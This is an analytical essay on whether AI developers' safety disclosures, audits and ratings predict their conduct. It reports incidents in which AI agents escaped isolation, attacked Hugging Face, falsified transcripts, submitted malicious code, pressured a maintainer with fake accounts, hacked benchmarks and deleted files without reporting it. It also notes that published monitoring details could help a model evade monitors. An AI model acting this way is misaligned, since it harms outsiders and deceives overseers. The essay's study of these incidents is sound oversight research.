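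It is much harder for an outside evaluator to vouch that a report leaves nothing out than to vouch that what it says is true. Milgrom's buyer also had to check for omissions. The evaluator needs a complete record of the tests the developer ran, including abandoned ones, and of the model version used in each. The evaluator also needs to question staff, in case a test is missing from the record.

Suppose a developer ran 200 tests and left five bad results out of its report. An evaluator who examines 20 of the tests at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. The evaluator would have to examine about 90 to have a 95% chance. If the developer chose which records to show, the evaluator might never find any, and could still truthfully report that everything examined was in order.

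Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and current practice reaches this level at best. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An outside evaluator's approval today therefore means that it found no serious problem in the material it saw. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and they want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

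Some states have begun to require or regulate audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its transparency rules. California enacted two laws in September 2026, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association warned that California was creating a separate regime before national and international standards had settled. If an audit checks only whether a company kept its promises, a developer with a vague framework could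 pass easily.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model remotely, through the same kind of connection that customers use. They can measure what the model does but can't check whether anyone at the company reads the alerts when it misbehaves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. They can inspect monitoring systems, read internal documents and question staff. Banks, nuclear plants and food factories already have on-site inspections.

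METR did the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. The reviewers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

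Inviting evaluators in comes closer to meeting Spence's condition for an informative signal than publishing a long report does. A careless developer has more for evaluators to find, and it can't use AI to produce a convincing monitoring system as easily as a convincing document. But a developer that chooses when evaluators visit and which systems they examine can direct them to whatever works best. Charnock and colleagues describe alternatives, including unannounced visits and visits triggered by an incident.

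One proposal would have assessments run continuously and evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would have to give reasons for denying any request for information. These terms go well beyond the frameworks of late 2025, in which no developer promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

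Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting the idea, and readers can learn little from even a firm commitment until its terms are public. They will learn more when evaluators first find something embarrassing and the company has to decide whether to let them publish it.

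Companies also have legitimate reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators access. Evaluators working on site may come across trade secrets, and their questions take up staff time. They may also uncover misconduct that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, limits on what evaluators can take away, and waiting periods before they can work for a competitor. These measures help protect trade secrets, but they do little to reassure a company that fears what evaluators will find.

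### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish the evidence behind their verdicts on a company's safety, as well as the verdicts themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, reasons that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for an auditor to confirm or refute. A verdict would therefore rest on the evaluator's judgement about an unsolved problem, and without the evidence, readers would have to take it on trust.

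Cotra expects published evidence to help in three ways. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they struggle to share privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving quickly, could help set standards. Other experts could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly evaluator.

Cotra's view conflicts in part with that of Brundage and colleagues, who argue that many details should remain confidential and need experts to interpret them. They would give boards and some regulators the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version. This arrangement works for financial accounts because auditors share standards, so a short opinion has a fairly clear meaning. AI safety has no such standards yet, which strengthens Cotra's case for publishing the evidence.

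Her first benefit is also the main commercial objection. If competitors can copy a monitoring method from a report, the company that paid to develop it loses an advantage, and some safety evidence also reveals how the company works. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's October assessment. A detailed description of a monitoring system could also help attackers, or a misaligned model that read the report, evade it. A company could reduce this danger by fixing weaknesses before evaluators describe them, but nobody knows how to fix some weaknesses, and these may be the ones the public most needs to hear about.

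Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time will prevent complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, explained its methods but left out METR's code and the instructions it gave its AI agents. Cotra works for METR, which conducts this kind of investigation and would gain from greater demand for it. But publishing the evidence also makes METR's own mistakes easier to find, which is some reason to think she is sincere.

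### Models that never leave the company

Developers use some of their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. The Hugging Face attack showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. SB 53 requires public reports only for deployed models, and it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use.

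Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. In Europe, a developer's report to the AI Office must describe how the developer uses the model, including to develop and test other models.

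Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither set of rules specifies exactly what a developer should disclose. They propose questions about four subjects: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who is in charge. The questions include how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get a model to consistently fool its monitors.

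Numbers would make evasive answers easier to spot. A company can write that it maintains strong human oversight whether experts review 90% of changes or 5%, but reporting a percentage would commit it to a specific claim. If it reported 90% one quarter and 60% the next, readers would know that oversight had weakened or that the company had changed how it counted.

Companies could object that the answers would help rivals. A sudden shift of computing power to internal work might reveal a new project long before its release, and competitors might speed up in response, much as they do in Ding's model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish broad summaries, delay some details, and give the most sensitive figures only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that companies would still risk embarrassment, since a regulator could find their practices alarming.

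Developers already publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff estimated an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and its risk reports cover models that only staff use. Because no law requires such public reports, they are better evidence that a company is willing to be open than the risk summaries in its system cards, which SB 53 now requires. But a productivity gain also impresses investors, so a figure for how much of the models' work nobody checks would be more convincing.

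### Government tests with unpublished criteria

The US government also tests leading models before release, but it has not published the standard it applies. A July 2026 TechCrunch article, summarised in CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), examined how little was known about the government's approval of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the government's framework for evaluating models and then sued for it. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government handed over 132 pages in September, almost all of them redacted.

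Outsiders can't tell how much a government's approval of a model should reassure them unless they know the approval criteria. If 95% of safe models would pass but only 10% of dangerous ones would, approval should raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of 9.5. If 80% of dangerous models would also pass, the factor is only about 1.2. The government may also be testing for something narrower than the public assumes, such as danger to its own computer systems.

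Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass, and an enemy could learn which attacks worry the government most. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the subjects it tests, the kind of result that would block a release, and how many models have failed. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, argues that secret criteria also invite corruption and abuse of power. If officials can delay a release under rules that nobody else can read, a company may have reason to please them in ways unrelated to safety.

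The secrecy also makes developers' own choices harder to interpret. When Anthropic did not show Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute, for example, outsiders had no published American rule to check. A developer could exploit this uncertainty by letting readers assume that the government was responsible for an omission the developer had chosen.

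## Whether disclosure predicts how a developer behaves

If a developer's disclosures reveal its safety posture, they should help readers predict what it will do. Testing this requires a record of what each developer had published by a given date, and evidence of its later conduct from people who did not rely on its documents. That evidence could come from outside tests of its models, incidents that other organisations discovered, or the sales and research time it gave up for safety. Such evidence is limited for AI developers, but two incidents in July 2026 and test results from December 2026 allow a rough attempt.

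### Ratings built from documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety, but its evidence includes their own disclosures. The summer edition assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public material such as model cards, research papers and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged the grades.

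Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

These grades cannot show whether disclosure predicts conduct, because they partly measure disclosure. The institute attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its "relatively strong transparency". If a rating gives equal weight to disclosure and conduct, and the two are unrelated but vary equally among companies, the rating will still have a correlation of about 0.71 with disclosure. The survey answers also come from the companies, and Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight in the previous edition had responded. The transparency index is even less suitable because,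 as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, its scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put into reporting.

The safety index does include some evidence of conduct, such as military contracts and Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Its reviewers concluded that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. But the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much of a grade reflects conduct and how much reflects paperwork.

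### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the index's assessment of OpenAI can serve as a forecast. OpenAI ranked second overall and first for risk assessment. But the institute had also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before deploying them widely within the company. This recommendation came closer to identifying the problem than the rankings did, although the agents escaped during a test and not in everyday use.

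Outsiders had some warning of what OpenAI's models could do. In May, university researchers published ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that OpenAI helped run the benchmark and that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of its 898 tasks. Forkast reports that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model METR had evaluated.

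OpenAI had not told the public about more specific internal warnings. According to its technical report of 26 August, its agents had found an unexpected way to communicate with one another in May and had compromised an internal system in early July, causing an outage. A model that only OpenAI used was responsible for much of the later attack, so someone who had read every published system card would have known little about that model.

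Hugging Face revealed the attack on 16 July, five days after it began, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. At first it understood the attack mainly as a security problem. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has updated since July, that it later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This explanation is more damaging because a company that can patch a security hole may not know how to correct what a model has learned.

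The day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison summarised the agents' motive for the attack as stealing the answers to the test, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, which is worrying because investigators depend on such records.

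OpenAI chose the investigation's dates and questions, excluded its own response and planned fixes, and could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected decisions about drafting and redaction. However, OpenAI twice invited the team back after it raised questions about the data, and supplied more data each time. A company that only wanted to advertise an outside review could have stopped after the first visit.

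METR's report therefore establishes much more about the agents than about the company. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation could take weeks or months and would also examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

OpenAI's later conduct is mixed evidence. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A pause delays research and gives rivals an opening, so it is better evidence of priorities than a promise to be careful. But a company that cared little about safety might also have paused with so many people watching.

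### The British test of Mythos 5

In the other incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents under test attacked outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Anthropic had published several warnings about this kind of behaviour. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview described the model getting around a permission restriction, and its June card for Mythos 5 reported declines in safety. A careful reader of these documents could have predicted that a Claude model would sometimes break rules to finish a task, but it would have been much harder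 to predict that it would try to manipulate a stranger.

Muncaster (2026) reported the incident on 5 August in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, about a week after the institute noticed it. The institute ran the test and announced the result, so the speed of disclosure is no evidence of Anthropic's candour. It is better evidence of the institute's candour, because journalists, including Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, were writing about a failure in the institute's own laboratory.

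In October the institute published a further study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved less than the figures suggest. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but it risked little by using such strong language because the institute had already described what happened.

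In both incidents, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards used in public products so they could measure what the models could do. Anthropic had also disclosed in July that Claude models hacked three companies during other tests, again without the monitoring and filters used on its public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish may therefore not represent how they use their models. A system card can accurately describe the product on sale but be of little help in predicting an accident inside a laboratory.

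These incidents may make the companies with the best disclosure look worst because those companies detect and report a larger share of their failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's agents escape twice a year and a careless developer's six times. If the careful developer detects and reports 90% of its incidents and the careless one 10%, the public will hear of 1.8 a year from the first and 0.6 from the second. Counting reported incidents would make the careful developer look worse. Counts of incidents that victims discover, as Hugging Face did, are less distorted in this way, though victims miss some too. Embedded assessments could help by having outsiders check how well each company detects its own failures.

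### Admissions against interest

People rarely invent facts that would damage them, which is why American courts accept some second-hand statements as evidence when the speaker had a lot to lose by making them. For the same reason, an AI developer's report that its model blackmails, cheats or breaks out of a test is easier to believe than a report that the model is safe.

An admission can also be strong evidence that a developer is careful about safety, provided careless developers would seldom make it. Good results are weaker evidence because almost everyone publishes them. If careful developers publish their good results 95% of the time and careless ones 90%, seeing one should raise a reader's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to only 51%.

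Bad results are different because a developer has to find them first. Suppose careful developers find a certain fault 60% of the time and publish it in 70% of those cases, while careless developers, who look less hard, find it 20% of the time and publish it in 25% of those cases. A careful developer then has a 42% chance of publishing the fault and a careless one a 5% chance. The same reader should be 89% sure that a developer that publishes it is careful. This calculation assumes that careless developers' models have the fault about as often as careful developers' models do. If careless developers' models had it much more often, publishing it would be weaker evidence of care.

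The evidence also becomes weaker if developers have more to gain from candour. If careless developers published 80% of the faults they found, because customers had come to admire frankness or because a law required it, the reader should be only 72% sure. A well-chosen admission can lead readers to trust the rest of the document more, and it lets the company describe the problem in its own words before a critic does. An account of a model outwitting its testers also suggests that the model is clever, so Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 decoding the answers may have impressed some customers as well as worrying them.

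A company's admissions of its own mistakes are harder to turn into advertising. Few customers would be impressed by Anthropic's admission of flaws in its training environments, or by OpenAI's acknowledgement that its monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses hard tasks that gave agents no safe way out, a fault in how people set up the work.

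Timing matters as well. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins about ten days after OpenAI's admission, when a similar discovery would have surprised fewer people. Both statements were useful, but either company would have revealed more about itself by going first. An admission may also be incomplete. OpenAI told California about many more incidents than it had disclosed publicly.

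### How often models cheat

Outside tests can measure a model's behaviour without relying on what the developer or the model says about it. The AI Security Institute found that models that had tried to cheat did not consistently admit it when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so developers cannot train their models on them.

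| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's results are more independent than those in a system card, though the company has commercial ties to the industry. IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), a reprint of the company's announcement, says that Gray Swan pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, and it created 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It still published a very poor result for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL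 on attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

The cheating rates roughly match the AI Safety Index. Ranking the companies by their best results in the table gives the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, and the index differs only in putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. But four of the 24 possible rankings match the index at least this closely, so unrelated measures would agree this well one time in six. Using Google's worst model instead puts Google behind xAI and raises the chance to three in eight.

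Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. A single company-wide intention would not explain why Google appears to be both one of the more careful developers and the least careful of all. Different teams, training budgets and release dates are more likely causes. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and its values are unlikely to have changed that much between two releases. The estimates are also imprecise, with a margin of error for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

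Developers can influence how much their models cheat. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute concluded that the rate depends substantially on training methods, including alignment training, and not only on raw ability, The Decoder reports. A high rate could therefore mean that a developer neglected the problem or tried and failed to solve it.

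Customers do not want an agent that deletes other people's files or pretends to have finished, so even a company interested only in revenue would try to prevent cheating. A low cheating rate is therefore welcome but, like a good score on a safety benchmark that rises with general ability, may reveal little about what the company would sacrifice. The ranking of developers also depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest against the hidden attacks that defeated Nvidia's. OpenAI had the model with the lowest cheating rate only months after its agents had cheated on an enormous scale. It may have fixed much of the problem, or Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may not reproduce what led to July's attack, in which many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

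### Evidence from pollution reporting

Researchers can more easily compare what companies disclose with what they do in environmental reporting, where many more companies publish and outsiders can estimate their emissions. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied 4,750 public companies from 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of relevant environmental indicators each company disclosed with the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators represented. A large gap meant that the company disclosed mostly its less harmful indicators. For example, a company that disclosed eight of ten indicators but left out the two responsible for 80% of its damage would have disclosed 80% of its indicators but only 20% of its damage, a gap of 60 percentage points.

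The most damaging companies were less selective than others in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. They probably expected critics to notice selective reporting. A reader who took a more representative report as a sign of a cleaner company would therefore often have been wrong.

Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, compared the climate disclosure scores of 200 large European companies in 2023 with their emissions relative to their size. The gap between reporting and performance was smaller at companies that used more renewable energy or invested more in environmental improvements. It was wider at companies in a leading stock index. It also appeared wider at companies that had endorsed a voluntary reporting framework, but the sample included few companies that hadn't. These results fit Spence's theory, since using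 renewable energy and investing in improvements cost much more than endorsing a framework. But buying cleaner electricity directly lowers the emissions that a company counts, so the renewable energy result is partly a product of how the gap was measured.

Neither outside approval of a company's climate targets nor the number of financial analysts following the company helped to explain the gap. When Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki replaced the disclosure score with another agency's environmental rating, the effect of stock index membership disappeared, but the effect of renewable energy remained. Some companies therefore looked like greenwashers under one rating but not the other.

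Their review of earlier research adds two findings relevant to system cards. One study linked voluntary disclosure to better environmental performance only when the information was hard and verifiable. For narrative descriptions, the relationship was unclear or even opposite. Another study found that companies with poor environmental records devoted more space to environmental issues.

These results support treating long discussions of safety with caution, giving more weight to facts that outsiders can check, and looking at what a company spends. They also suggest that the most closely watched AI developers may disclose more because they expect to be caught, whatever their priorities. Finally, they support checking whether a conclusion about a developer holds with a different index or benchmark.

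The comparison with emissions disclosure is weaker where it depends on measurement. Companies often calculate their own emissions, but they use common units and shared rules, and AI developers have no agreed unit for the risk of a catastrophe. Factories also pollute every year, while serious AI accidents are rare. Unlike a polluter, an AI developer has a commercial reason to publicise some of its hazards, because a customer may buy a model for the same hacking skill that makes it dangerous, whereas higher emissions don't help a mill sell steel.

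There are also far fewer AI developers to study. In a study of 200 companies, a correlation of about 0.14 between disclosure and conduct would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a study of the twelve AI developers that had published safety frameworks by late 2025, the correlation would have to be about 0.58, so the study could easily fail to detect a moderate relationship.
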